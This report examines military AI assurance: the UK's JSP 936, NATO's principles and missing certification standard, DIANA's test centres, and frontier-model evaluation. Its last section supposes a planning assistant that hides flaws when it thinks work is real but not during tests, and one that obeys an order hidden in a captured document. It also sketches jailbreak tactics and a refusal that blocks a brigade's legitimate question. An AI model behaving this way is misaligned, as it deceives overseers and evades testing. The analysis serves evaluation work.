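The MOD doesn't appear to have published a new version of the directive or the results of the review that was due by November 2026. The public text is still version 1.1, which the MOD issued in November 2024. The MOD could have done the review privately and found that no changes were needed, but this seems unlikely given how many gaps its own officers reported.

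The MOD may be planning to make its changes elsewhere. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan*, from June 2026, promises a new strategic approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and responsible use. It doesn't explain whether the frameworks will replace JSP 936 or apply alongside it. A new government has since taken office, and Cole and Wilkinson wrote in October 2026 that it had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. A team starting a project now has to follow a directive that the MOD might soon rewrite. The possible rewrite is a poor reason to delay testing, because almost any new framework would require evidence that the system works.

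The plan's section on AI lists four specific investments over four years:

| Investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER, which develops tools to support decisions, and other preparations for advanced AI | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders make decisions | £80 million |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |

None of this £300 million is set aside for assurance. Projects can pay for testing from their own budgets, and the taskforce will have to do so to process intelligence with the "high degree of assurance" the plan promises. But the taskforce works in sprints of six to nine months, and a team running late may be tempted to save time and money by testing less.

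Separate funding would be particularly useful for needs that several projects share. One short project might not be able to afford the tens of thousands of new labelled pictures needed to show that a model's errors are very rare. A central team could collect and guard the pictures for several projects, and its testers would have no stake in any of the models passing. The plan promises to develop the DAIC and recruit more AI specialists, some of whom could do this work, but it describes the DAIC as a centre for delivering AI.

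Staff will also have more reason to adopt AI than to question it. In the June 2026 letter, the MOD's leaders promised every civil servant objectives for AI, ranging from basic learning to automating work and transforming plans for military capability. They value "responsible" use and want to reward improvements based on evidence, but they list no objective for assurance. Officials may therefore find it easier to get credit at their annual review for automating a report than for spending the same time discovering that the automated report is wrong.

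## What do NATO's principles require, and what became of its certification standard?

NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use commit its members to using AI lawfully, keeping people accountable for it and testing it throughout its life, but they don't define what a system must achieve to pass. NATO planned to turn them into concrete checks through a certification standard, due by the end of 2023. As of 5 December 2026, no such standard was public.

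### The six principles

NATO adopted the principles in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. NATO and its members commit to following them for any AI they develop or consider deploying, so the principles cover products bought from companies as well as software that armed forces write themselves. A year later, NATO confirmed in its Autonomy Implementation Plan that they also apply to autonomous systems that use AI.

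Lawfulness means following national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable". Responsibility and accountability require care and judgement, with clear human responsibility for the results. Explainability and traceability require that people can understand a system adequately and review its sources and procedures. For example, if the model that finds lorries in drone pictures raises a false alarm, a reviewer should be able to find out which version was running and which pictures it was trained on. Bias mitigation means taking active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data.

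NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and AI that is "appropriately understandable", but reasonable people could disagree about what counts as appropriate for a given system. The remaining principles, reliability and governability, include more that a tester could check.

### Reliability

Every AI application needs an explicit, well-defined use case. Its safety, security and robustness must be tested and assured within that use case throughout the application's life. An auditor could ask a project team for the written use case, the tests that cover it and any tests done since the latest update. A team without a written use case isn't following the principle, even if its model scores well.

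However, a use case can be much looser than an operational design domain (ODD). "Finding vehicles in drone pictures for an analyst" is explicit, and most people would call it well defined, but it doesn't mention snow, dusk or altitude. A team could test its model only on summer pictures and truthfully say that every test fell within the use case. The UK's directive JSP 936 is stricter because it requires tests across the whole ODD, including its boundaries.

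NATO's reliability principle also doesn't specify how well a system must perform, so in effect it mainly requires testing. One model might find 930 of 1,000 lorries and another only 600, and both could comply if their teams had tested them properly.

Under NATO's principles, testing should include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The "and/or" means a member can use its own procedures alone. Countries have long had such procedures for aircraft, but NATO did not start work on a certification standard for AI until sixteen months after adopting the principles. Most kinds of military AI probably had no established certification procedure in 2021.

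### Governability

Under this principle, people must be able to interact appropriately with a system and detect and avoid unintended consequences. They must also be able to take steps such as disengaging the system or switching it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

Stopping a system is the easiest of these to test. Suppose an uncrewed vehicle carries ammunition along a track and is required to halt within two seconds of an order. (These figures, and those in the later examples, are invented.) Testers can send the order 300 times, at different speeds and on different slopes, and time each stop. They also need to test the vehicle under jamming, because an enemy will try to block the radio order. The principle gives no guidance on whether the vehicle should halt when it loses the signal. If it keeps going, nobody can order it to stop, but if it halts, an enemy can stop the delivery by jamming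 the signal.

Detecting unintended behaviour is harder, because someone first has to write down what the vehicle is meant to do. Leaving the track, for example, might be a fault or a sensible way around a crater.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the vehicle misbehaves in one hour of driving out of 1,000. Monitoring software catches 95% of those hours, but also raises a false alarm in 2% of normal ones. Over 10,000 hours, the crew would get nine or ten real alarms and about 200 false ones. With only about one alarm in 22 being real, the crew would probably start to ignore them. The vehicle would still comply on paper, because the crew could detect most of its faults. A useful standard would have to limit false alarms as well as missed faults.

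A research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization examined "meaningful human control" of military AI and outlined methods for keeping proper oversight of increasingly autonomous systems, GovConExec reports. Designers may find these methods useful, but the research report doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them.

### What force the principles have

The principles are a political commitment. NATO calls them a "baseline" for its members, notes that some already have national principles, and says they don't replace any existing obligation. Even the principle of lawfulness adds little legal force, because the laws it refers to already bind members.

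NATO has more control over its own headquarters and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise, than over its members. In the 2021 strategy, it promised to assess risks or impacts before it deploys AI, but the strategy contains no matching promise from members. Members own most of the alliance's equipment and, as NATO (2025) acknowledges in its Rapid Adoption Action Plan, carry out almost all capability development nationally. The firmest commitments therefore cover only a small part of the AI that NATO countries use.

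If the British Army ignored the principles, NATO could impose no penalty, although allies might ask ministers awkward questions. JSP 936 has much more practical effect on a British project, because it sets out what staff must do and who has to approve it.

### How they compare with the UK's principles

The MOD's claim that its five principles align closely with NATO's six is mostly fair.

| NATO, 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 |
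|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle, but teams must take legal advice |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Reliability | Reliability |
| Governability | No separate principle, but JSP 936 requires limits on behaviour and a duty to halt |
| Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| No equivalent | Human-centricity |

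Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that NATO's list strongly reflects five principles that the US Defense Department adopted the year before NATO adopted its own. Governability is one of those five, which probably explains why NATO has it as a separate principle and the UK doesn't. This makes little practical difference, because the MOD covers most of the same requirements elsewhere.

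NATO's explainability principle requires AI to be understandable and transparent, while the MOD's "understanding" principle concerns what people know. The training card *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development for UK Defence?* applies the MOD's principle to developers, operators and decision-makers.

Suppose the lorry model comes with a complete record of its training pictures and a clear 200-page manual, but a unit uses it on patrol the day after receiving it. The model could satisfy NATO's principle, because anyone with time to read the manual could understand it, but the unit would fail the MOD's, because its analysts don't yet know that the model mistakes hay trailers for lorries. Even if the model had a perfect NATO certificate, the British Army would still have to check whether each unit had learned to use it.

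### The standard that was due in 2023

Besides the reliability principle, NATO's 2021 strategy already called for adequate security certification requirements for AI, such as tailored audits to "stress-test" it against interference. NATO gave the job of writing a broader standard, based on all six principles, to the Data and AI Review Board (DARB), which its defence ministers approved in October 2022.

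Each member nominates one person to the board. NATO's founding terms for the board list the certification standard as one of its key products, alongside toolkits for responsible AI. It was to be a "process standard", covering how people develop and use AI rather than how well a particular product performs.

Under the terms, NATO's own bodies must ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". Both before and after it is issued, the people leading those bodies' AI projects periodically assess their own work against the principles. Member countries may use the toolkits but are not required to. The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

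Self-assessment takes few resources and may help a team notice something it had missed. But *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine learning, attributes people's reliance on certificates to the independent experts who carry out the checks, the reputation of the accredited organisation, and the criteria used. A project leader who assesses their own project isn't independent, and the criteria are vague without a finished standard.

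When the board first met on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) said that the standard would help companies and institutions across the alliance make sure that new AI and data projects followed international law and NATO's values. It would include quality controls and turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability. The standard was due by the end of 2023.

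This gave a new board less than eleven months, a deadline that looks very optimistic. Its members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists from the 30 countries then in NATO, as well as Finland and Sweden, which were about to join. They had to agree on checks that would work for cyber defence, image analysis and climate change research, all areas where NATO was trying out AI.

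The deadline for the standard had passed by May 2024. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, lists the creation of the board among NATO's milestones but no finished standard. Nguyen also gives a likely reason for the delay, that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards for it. In November 2024, the MOD's directive JSP 936 still described the standard as under development.

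### What the 2024 strategy added

In July 2024, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy. The public version is a summary, and Breaking Defense found few details in it.

The biggest change is the attention to generative AI. NATO distinguishes narrow AI, which is designed for specific tasks, from frontier and foundation models, which can do many complex tasks. It says that using generative AI as soon as possible, where applicable, is "vital", but that the safety concerns are significant, particularly for military use.

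Despite this distinction, the summary adds no principles for generative AI. The same six apply, which is a problem because reliability requires a well-defined use case and NATO describes frontier models as multi-purpose. A member could address this by approving a model for one use at a time, such as summarising supply reports but not drafting plans of attack. It would then need a way to detect when staff use the model for a task it wasn't approved for.

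NATO said it wanted a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. It also said it needed to learn more about the available testing services, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification functions, and how mature they were. It would then draw up a "baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certification. The summary sets no deadlines and mentions neither the DARB nor its certification standard.

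A recommendation is weaker than a standard. The plan also suggests that the board began writing its standard before NATO knew who could apply it.

The summary's most concrete proposal is an alliance-wide "landscape" for TEVV that would give members access to a range of laboratories, test sites and "sandboxes" (controlled environments for trying out software). In 2021, NATO said only that national test centres "could" support its work on AI, but in 2024 it said the landscape "will" use the test centres affiliated with its accelerator, DIANA.

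NATO wants these facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows all six principles. A laboratory can test much of an application's reliability and time how quickly a vehicle stops. But it can't establish whether someone will be clearly responsible for the vehicle in a unit that starts using it six months later, because that depends on the unit's orders and chain of command. Some of the principles therefore need checks in the units.

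### What has appeared since

NATO's public timeline of its innovation work records the start of the certification standard in February 2023 but not its completion. The page was updated on 30 November 2026, but the timeline's last entries are from July 2026. A standard finished before then would probably appear, since the timeline includes events as minor as the launch of a web portal. McDermid, in *Encoded Bias*, a commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, also finds that NATO has no overarching standard for monitoring whether military AI mitigates bias.

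NATO may have a version that it uses internally. That would have some value, because the founding terms put NATO's own bodies first, but it wouldn't help the companies that NATO said in 2023 the standard was for.

NATO also does not appear to have published the board's toolkits or any assessment templates. McDermid describes a 2026 paper by the Science and Technology Organization that proposes a way to assess AI systematically against the six principles. The proposal builds on an existing model for evaluating how automated systems handle uncertain information. McDermid thinks gaps in measurement remain, including for the trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate. For example, a voice-control system might often fail to recognise commands from women. If its developers made it accept less certain matches, it would recognise more of these commands but also respond to more background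 chatter. An assessor would need to know how many of these false responses are tolerable.

NATO often gets its members to use the same technical rules through standardisation agreements, or STANAGs. STANAG 5636 is relevant to AI, but it standardises metadata, the labels that describe data. NATO's data strategy says this is so that people can search for the data. If every drone picture were labelled with its date and location, a tester could quickly collect 2,000 pictures taken in Norway in January, but the labels wouldn't show whether a model can find the lorries in those pictures.

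Even NATO's rules for data are incomplete. In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, warned that using AI in surveillance required near-term agreements on policies and data standards, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026).

The closest thing to a NATO certificate is the Innovation Badge, which NATO introduced in its 2025 action plan. It covers new technology in general, and the first badges are for counter-drone systems. A NATO official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026) said, "It's not a certification". Testers follow agreed procedures and score a product from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy. The official compared this to Common Criteria, an established scheme for evaluating the security of IT products.

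NATO chose a badge partly because formal certification would be too slow. UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* reports that NATO also saved time by adapting a civilian European standard for testing counter-drone systems, and that it planned to award the first badges in September 2026. On 5 November, NATO opened an online marketplace with 16 counter-drone products from five companies. *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) describes the four scenarios that NATO matches these products to. One is protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long, moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

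Scores for such specific tasks should help buyers a lot. They provide some of the evidence needed for the reliability principle, but they don't cover most of the other principles. A system could score nine out of ten for protecting convoys without anyone having decided who is accountable if it brings down a civilian drone. The action plan says that members will adopt new technology in line with the Principles of Responsible Use, but it doesn't require systems to be checked against those principles before they get the badge.

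### What a certificate could cover

A certificate could apply to a product, to the process for making and using it, or to an organisation. Each type is difficult to apply to AI that changes after approval.

A product certificate is the most informative kind for a buyer, but strictly it covers only one version. If a supplier updates its model every month and certification takes four months, the certificate will be four versions out of date when it arrives. Innovation Badges have the same problem, because each applies to the configuration that NATO tested. A significant change requires another test, while a minor one may not. When UK Defence Journal asked what counts as a significant change, NATO was still negotiating this with its members.

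That line will be hard to draw, because even routine retraining can change numbers throughout a model. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the lorry model finds 93% of lorries when it is certified, and each monthly update lowers that figure by one percentage point, a change everyone considers minor. After a year it finds 81%. To prevent this, testers need to compare each new version with the certified one, not with last month's.

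A process certificate can remain valid after an update if the team keeps working in the same way, which is a good reason for the DARB's decision to write a process standard. But two teams can follow the same process and produce very different models, for example if one has 20,000 training pictures from several countries and the other has 2,000 from a single exercise. The process can also change if a supplier switches to another company's base model or starts using software to label its training pictures. The certifier would then have to decide whether the certificate still applied.

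An organisation can be certified as able to develop or use AI in line with a standard. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of methods for governing and engineering AI, individuals could be certified in the same way. A single certificate for an organisation could cover dozens of products, which would keep the cost down, but it provides the least information about any one of them. A company certified for its work on image recognition might later start selling language models or lose its best testers.

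Aviation uses evidence about process to approve products. The *Catalogue* gives the example of DO-178C, a standard used in approving aerospace software, which is largely about how engineers specify, write and test it. NATO could similarly certify a supplier's process and require a short test of every new version. This wouldn't work as well as in aviation, because engineers can't trace a learned model's behaviour back to detailed requirements. But combining the two checks would catch a bad update sooner than a process certificate alone, and cost less than certifying every version from scratch.

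The *Catalogue* warns that certification is usually complex, expensive and slow, so any of these schemes would be hardest on the start-ups that NATO wants to attract. It also points out that people can forge certificates. A public register listing each certificate and the version it covers would largely solve this problem and show buyers when a certificate was out of date.

### Are broad principles enough?

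Broad principles have the advantage that 32 countries can agree on them. The words "as applicable" in the lawfulness principle, for example, allow countries with different treaty obligations to accept the same text. General wording also lasts longer, and NATO kept all six principles when it revised the strategy, even though it had adopted them about a year before the release of ChatGPT. The principles also give officers from different countries a shared vocabulary, so a Dutch officer and a Polish one will mean roughly the same thing by a system's "use case".

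National control is another reason. Governments decide what their armed forces buy and answer to their own parliaments if a purchase goes wrong. They might not accept a pass mark from NATO, and a pass mark that all of them accepted might be too low. If most countries wanted a model to find 95% of lorries but one would agree only to 80%, the compromise could be close to 80%. Suppliers might then treat that figure as good enough, even where a buyer would otherwise have asked for more.

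But without thresholds, countries can claim compliance based on very different evidence. Suppose one country tests a model on 100 randomly chosen pictures and another on 30,000, and neither finds a mistake. With 95% confidence, the first can conclude that the failure rate is below about 3%, and the second that it is below about 0.01%. Both can say that they tested the model within its use case, as NATO's reliability principle requires.

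NATO also does not enforce the principles. It has no inspectors and publishes no record of which members follow them. McDermid is concerned that companies in NATO's accelerator are developing military AI without NATO rules for measuring whether it reproduces bias. National rules may cover some of these companies, but this will vary by country.

National control is a good reason for letting members choose their own standards, but it doesn't explain why there is still no public standard for NATO's headquarters and agencies. The DARB's founding terms oblige them to comply with one once it exists. They may need it soon, since the alliance's leaders said in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (July 2026) that they were "adopting powerful AI models".

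NATO could start without agreeing on any pass marks. It could publish the self-assessment form its project leaders use and require them to state the model version, the number of tests, the test conditions and the failures. Readers could then at least tell a test on 100 pictures from a test on 30,000. Members could use the same form if they found it helpful.

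## Does DIANA give NATO a way to test AI?

DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new defence technology, helps companies find somewhere to test their AI and pays part of the cost. But its public material describes no common method for testing AI and no score that a product has to reach. NATO's 2024 AI strategy relies on DIANA's test centres for testing across the alliance, so this affects more than the companies in the programme.

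### How the accelerator works

NATO's leaders agreed to create DIANA in 2021. All 32 members pay for it in the same proportions as NATO's other shared costs, and each has a seat on the board that sets its direction. DIANA spent €24.5 million in 2024 and asked members for €50 million for 2025, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), which contains DIANA's accounts and the findings of NATO's independent auditors.

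Each year DIANA publishes a set of challenges and invites companies to propose solutions. It chooses the subjects based on the priorities of NATO and its members, technology trends and the likely market (DIANA, 2026). The six challenges for 2027 include autonomy for uncrewed systems and data processing for surveillance, both of which will probably attract AI companies.

A successful company receives €100,000, six months of training and mentoring through an accelerator site, and access to the test centres. DIANA's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic* now lists 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres. That is fewer accelerator sites but more test centres than in March 2024, when The Quantum Insider's *DIANA, NATO’s Innovation Accelerator, Doubles The Size of Its Transatlantic Network* (2024) reported 23 and 182.

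A few companies go on to a second stage, now called Mission Track, which offers up to €300,000 more. DIANA also gives these companies extra money for testing (DIANA, 2026).

| Programme | Companies selected | Companies in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort, selected in 2023 | 44 | 10 |
| 2025 | 72 | 14 |
| 2026 | 150 | 15 |

DIANA (2026) reports that the 150 companies in the 2026 programme came from more than 3,600 proposals. The second stage has hardly grown, so the share of companies that reach it has fallen from almost a quarter to a tenth. Most of the new places therefore come without the extra testing money.

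The NATO Innovation Fund is separate from DIANA. NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* describes the Fund as a €1 billion venture capital fund that will invest over 15 years. DIANA gives companies grants without taking a share in them, whereas a venture capital fund normally buys a share. Only 24 NATO members take part in the Fund, and the United States, Canada and France are not among them. The Fund gives priority to DIANA companies with headquarters in participating countries. An investment from the Fund suggests that its managers expect a company to grow, but it is weak evidence that the company's AI works.

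### What the test centres can test

DIANA had no property or equipment of its own at the end of 2024. It relies on existing laboratories and test sites, which apply to join through their defence ministries. The owners include governments, universities and companies. The UK government's *NATO DIANA expansion* lists British centres for satellites and manufacturing, along with the Ministry of Defence (MOD) sites where QinetiQ provides testing.

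NATO's *DIANA Network*, a list with entries up to 2024, gives each centre's name, country and website, but not what it can test. Ten of Belgium's 15 entries belong to one biotechnology institute, with separate entries for its work on cancer, plants and microbes. Canada's include a wind tunnel and a vaccine research centre. Few of these facilities would be much use to a company testing a model that detects lorries in drone pictures. The total of more than 200 is therefore a poor measure of NATO's capacity to test AI.

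A map that DIANA (2023) published in July is more helpful because it lists AI among the specialities of test centres in Germany, France, Türkiye, Lithuania, Romania and several other countries. However, it groups the specialities by country rather than by site. Germany had nine sites and nine listed fields, including AI and hypersonics, and the map doesn't show how many of those sites could test AI.

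One centre that can clearly test AI is at the Politehnica university in Bucharest. UPB's *Test Center* offers computing power, its own test data, a first set of tools for explaining a model's decisions, and a driving simulator built on real data. A company with an uncrewed vehicle that carries ammunition along a track, for example, could use the simulator to see how the steering software handles thousands of bends and obstacles before risking a real vehicle. The results would be less useful for a muddy track with shell craters, unless the simulator's data include similar terrain. The company would also need a range, probably at another centre, to test the vehicle's brakes and jam its radio.

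A test centre's commercial owner may also compete with the companies that need to use the centre. For example, the list of test centres includes Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of uncrewed ground vehicles. Its staff must know a lot about how such vehicles fail, but a rival might be reluctant to bring them a new design.

The network is still growing. *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that DIANA's board approved a budget in June 2026 with five more centres in Romania. In October, NATO (2026) announced an agreement for DIANA and Ukraine to develop and test technology together. If this gives companies access to sites near the front, it could be more valuable for AI than another laboratory, because companies could test their models against real jamming and camouflage.

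### Who pays for a test, and who checks

DIANA's *Test Centres* says companies can apply for separate funding for testing, so the basic grant doesn't have to cover the fees. DIANA awarded about €1 million of this funding in 2024, or 4% of its spending. Even if only the 44 companies in the first cohort had shared it, they would have averaged about €23,000 each.

The €23,000 could pay for a useful first test but not for strong evidence that errors are very rare. At an invented price of €1 to take and label each picture, it would pay for 23,000 pictures, fewer than the roughly 30,000 needed to support a claim of less than one error in 10,000.

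DIANA's rules require the company to report on the testing and provide proof of payment. If the company doesn't carry out the tests, or the test centre doesn't confirm that they took place, DIANA can ask for its money back. The auditors found that companies had sent DIANA only their own invoices, for exactly the amounts in their funding agreements, and no proof that anyone had paid the test centres.

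DIANA replied that it accepts a company's invoice if the company has also submitted a satisfactory test report. A report is better evidence of testing than a receipt if someone at DIANA can judge it, but the company that writes the report also wants to sell the product. An invoice from the test centre would at least have independently confirmed that the company had been there. DIANA agreed with the auditors' recommendation to obtain such evidence.

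The auditors also criticised the larger grants because DIANA paid companies in advance, didn't ask them to account for how they spent the money, and had no contractual right to audit them. DIANA agreed to require more financial reporting but rejected the suggestion of paying the first €100,000 in instalments. It argued that companies mostly spend this money on taking part in the programme, which it already monitors. Its argument seems reasonable for a grant of this size.

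Some of DIANA's problems are those of a new organisation. James Appathurai, then its interim head, told DSEI Gateway that the staff had been "flying the plane and building it at the same time". DIANA's first version of its 2024 accounts included about €10 million in loan proceeds that it hadn't received that year. The auditors approved the corrected version, but they had found serious errors in every set of accounts since 2022. Members had also been slow to pay, and at the end of 2024 they still owed about €7.4 million for 2023 and 2024.

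### From a challenge to a military trial

MyLanguage, a Californian company, makes software that translates speech without an internet connection. DIANA selected the company through its 2024 call, for a challenge on data and information security (DIANA, 2025). The company then spent six months with an accelerator in Boston.

The MOD wanted a translator for medics working where communications are poor. DIANA's staff helped the ministry write a specification and then awarded the company a contract on the ministry's behalf. They used the Rapid Adoption Service, which lets a NATO member try a prototype and, if the demonstration succeeds, buy the product without another competition. By December 2025, an MOD medical innovation team was testing the translator in a trial called Project VERITAS.

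This is quick progress for a small foreign company, and a trial with medics is a good way to validate the translator because they will notice if it is too slow or can't cope with a groaning patient. But DIANA's account doesn't include the name of a test centre or any accuracy figures, so readers can't tell what testing the software had before it reached the medics.

Testing the software properly would take a lot of work. It supports 23 languages. If English is one of them, medics need translation in 44 directions, from English into each of the other languages and back. A dangerous mistake would be turning "I'm allergic to penicillin" into "I'm not allergic to penicillin". To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sentences in each direction contain a mistake like that, the MOD would need 299 sentences in a row without one in each direction, or 13,156 in total. Bilingual people would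 have to check the translations, and the sentences should be spoken in different accents and over helicopter noise.

The MOD must still meet the requirements of JSP 936 when DIANA has selected the company, but it could build on the programme's test reports if they are detailed enough.

### The AI challenge that skips the accelerator

In 2026 DIANA took a different route and began running "Dynamic Challenges" to find mature products that meet urgent needs. The first, its most ambitious AI project so far, is for AI and other software to add to the platforms that NATO and its members use to plan and run operations. In July, DIANA (2026) chose ten companies to receive €100,000 each. More than 400 had applied, according to *Onebrief Selected for NATO's Decision Superiority Challenge* (Lackey, 2026), an article by an executive at one of the ten.

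The companies spend up to two months in workshops with NATO commands instead of going to an accelerator site. There they work out what the software should do and what it needs before it can connect to NATO's systems. They then connect it to a simulated version of one of those systems and demonstrate it to the commands, which were due to assess all ten products by December 2026. Successful companies can win further contracts without another competition. DIANA doesn't mention the test centres when it describes these stages.

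There is a good case for this approach, because testing planning software depends more on military planners than on physical facilities such as wind tunnels. The officer in charge of NATO's side of the project promises to "test with the people who fight". Planners are also more likely than laboratory staff to notice that a tool gives them too much to read.

DIANA's selection criteria cover innovation, maturity, integration, military relevance and commercial prospects, but not reliability or robustness. Maturity is a poor substitute for these. DIANA asks for a technology readiness level of at least 7, which usually means that a prototype has worked in realistic surroundings, but a vehicle detector could reach that level and still miss one missile launcher in five.

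The stakes could be high because the challenge includes helping to identify and prioritise targets. DIANA's *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026) gives an example scenario in which radar picks up an unknown drone near a civilian airport. The software combines the radar data with rough video, calculates a "high probability" that the drone is hostile, and prompts a person for permission to neutralise it.

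That person needs to know how far to trust the probability. If the software gives many drones a 90% probability of being hostile, about nine in ten of them should be hostile. A demonstration in a simulator can't establish this, because whoever writes the scenario decides how many drones are hostile. Testers could get closer with recordings of real flights, including plenty of lost hobby drones and delivery drones. In DIANA's scenario, analysts check where the data came from and how reliable they are. However, the challenge sets no accuracy standard for the software itself, so the NATO commands would have to set their own before the demonstrations for the results to mean much.

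### From a list of facilities to a common test

DIANA's network provides buildings, equipment and experts. A common test regime would also require the centres to test the same things in comparable ways and report results in the same form.

In one line of a directory, Lithuania's innovation agency, Inovacijų agentūra (2026), credits DIANA with a "standardized framework" for technical validation. DIANA doesn't describe such a framework in its own account of the test centres. The agency may mean DIANA's standard procedure for test grants, which covers who gets money and what they report, but not how a centre should test a model.

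To see why common methods matter, suppose two companies have models that look for lorries. Model A finds 96% of them in daylight and 60% at dusk. Model B finds 90% in daylight and 80% at dusk. One test centre uses pictures of which 5% show dusk, and another uses pictures of which 40% do. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Centre with 5% dusk pictures | Centre with 40% dusk pictures |
|---|---|---|
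| Model A | 94% | 82% |
| Model B | 90% | 86% |

Model A appears to be eight percentage points better than Model B if A goes to the first centre and B to the second, but B appears to be better by about the same amount if they swap centres. Both centres have measured correctly, but a buyer who sees only one score for each model will mostly be comparing the centres' pictures.

NATO has already dealt with this problem for counter-drone systems, because its Innovation Badge relies on agreed test procedures and specific tasks. AI would need a separate procedure for each use, since a test of how well a system finds lorries doesn't measure how well it translates. NATO could begin with one or two common uses.

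Other parts of NATO could help write the procedures. Its Science and Technology Organization brings together researchers from member countries, and its work includes the 2026 proposal for assessing AI against NATO's six principles. Such research can supply a method, but someone still has to persuade the test centres to use it. The NATO Communications and Information Agency buys and runs many of the alliance's shared computer systems, so it could try a procedure on software that NATO staff are about to use.

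DIANA has some influence because it pays for tests. It requires a report from every company that receives a test grant, so it could require these reports to follow a standard form, with separate results for conditions such as daylight and dusk. It could also send one model to five test centres and see whether they reach the same result. National measurement institutes routinely compare their results in this way, and those of Denmark and Estonia are already in DIANA's network.

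## Do these methods work for frontier models?

The MOD's methods work for a frontier model once it has a defined job. A lorry detector has one job, so a team can test it across its operational design domain (ODD) and learn most of what it needs to know. A frontier model can draft a plan of attack, write a program and translate a prisoner's letter, and a team that tests its plans learns little about how well it writes programs.

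Dependability testing, which the MOD's directive JSP 936 requires, shows whether a system does a specified job under the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain, or ODD). Frontier evaluation tests what a general model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it behaves differently during testing. Britain's main government experts in frontier evaluation work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which can test the leading American models only if their makers agree.

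### One planning assistant, two tests

Take the language model that drafts courses of action for an army brigade, and suppose its developers built it on an American frontier model. (The figures in this and the later examples are invented.)

For the dependability test, the team gives the assistant 300 planning problems from its ODD. Umpires find a serious flaw in 24 of the draft plans, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably between about 5% and 12%. The team can compare this range with its target and with the record of human planners.

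A frontier evaluation starts with the underlying model. Testers might ask whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice make a nerve agent. To find the most it can do, they give it tools and many attempts, and sometimes reduce its safeguards. They also interpret success rates differently from dependability testers. If the model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts, a dependability tester would consider it far too unreliable for the job. But an attacker may need only one success, and in 20 independent attempts the model has an 88% chance of getting in at least once.

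The testers then restore the safeguards and try to get round them, which is called jailbreaking. They might tell the model that they are writing a novel, or split a forbidden request into several innocent-looking questions.

| Fault in the planning assistant | Dependability test | Frontier evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| It forgets the tanks' fuel | Should find it | Would miss it |
| Planners check only one draft in five | Should find it if real planners take part | Would miss it |
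| A persistent user can get instructions for making a nerve agent | Would probably miss it | Should find it |
| It obeys an order that the enemy hid in a captured document | Finds it if the team thought of this danger | May find the weakness, but not its effect on a plan |
| It behaves better when it suspects a test | Would probably miss it | Looks for it, but could still miss it |

The two tests can also give opposite results for the same behaviour. Suppose an officer asks how much explosive the engineers need to bring down the northern bridge, and the model refuses to answer. A frontier evaluator might count the refusal as a success, because a terrorist could ask the same question, but the brigade would count it as a failure. If the supplier removes the safeguard for military customers, the brigade gets its answer, but the published evaluation no longer describes the model the brigade is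 using.

The last fault in the table is the hardest to measure with ordinary statistics. Suppose the assistant hides a weakness in its plan in 5% of drafts when it treats the work as real, and never when it treats the work as a test. If it treats 80% of test problems and 10% of real ones as tests, the fault will appear in 1% of the drafts testers see and 4.5% of those the brigade receives. Adding more test problems of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Testers could make the problems look more like real work, for instance by using old orders with the dates changed. They could also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The AI Security Institute is researching this method with Google DeepMind, though the written reasoning may not include everything that affects the model's answer.

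A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a simulation. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament about several incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that some models had been told they were in a simulation and still believed it after they reached the real internet. This should worry anyone who trains a planning assistant on military exercises. An assistant that has seen 4,000 exercises and no wars might treat the first real river crossing as another exercise, in which losses don't matter.

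Frontier evaluation is therefore a necessary addition for some military uses, but its methods are unfinished. In November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

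### What AISI tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. They had got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks.

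Companies have made their safeguards harder to beat. AISI's testers used to need only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and by December 2025 they needed longer. But they could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. A buyer therefore can't assume that a supplier's safeguards will keep attackers out. Asking how long a skilled attacker would need to get round them, and whether anyone would notice the attempt, would be more useful.

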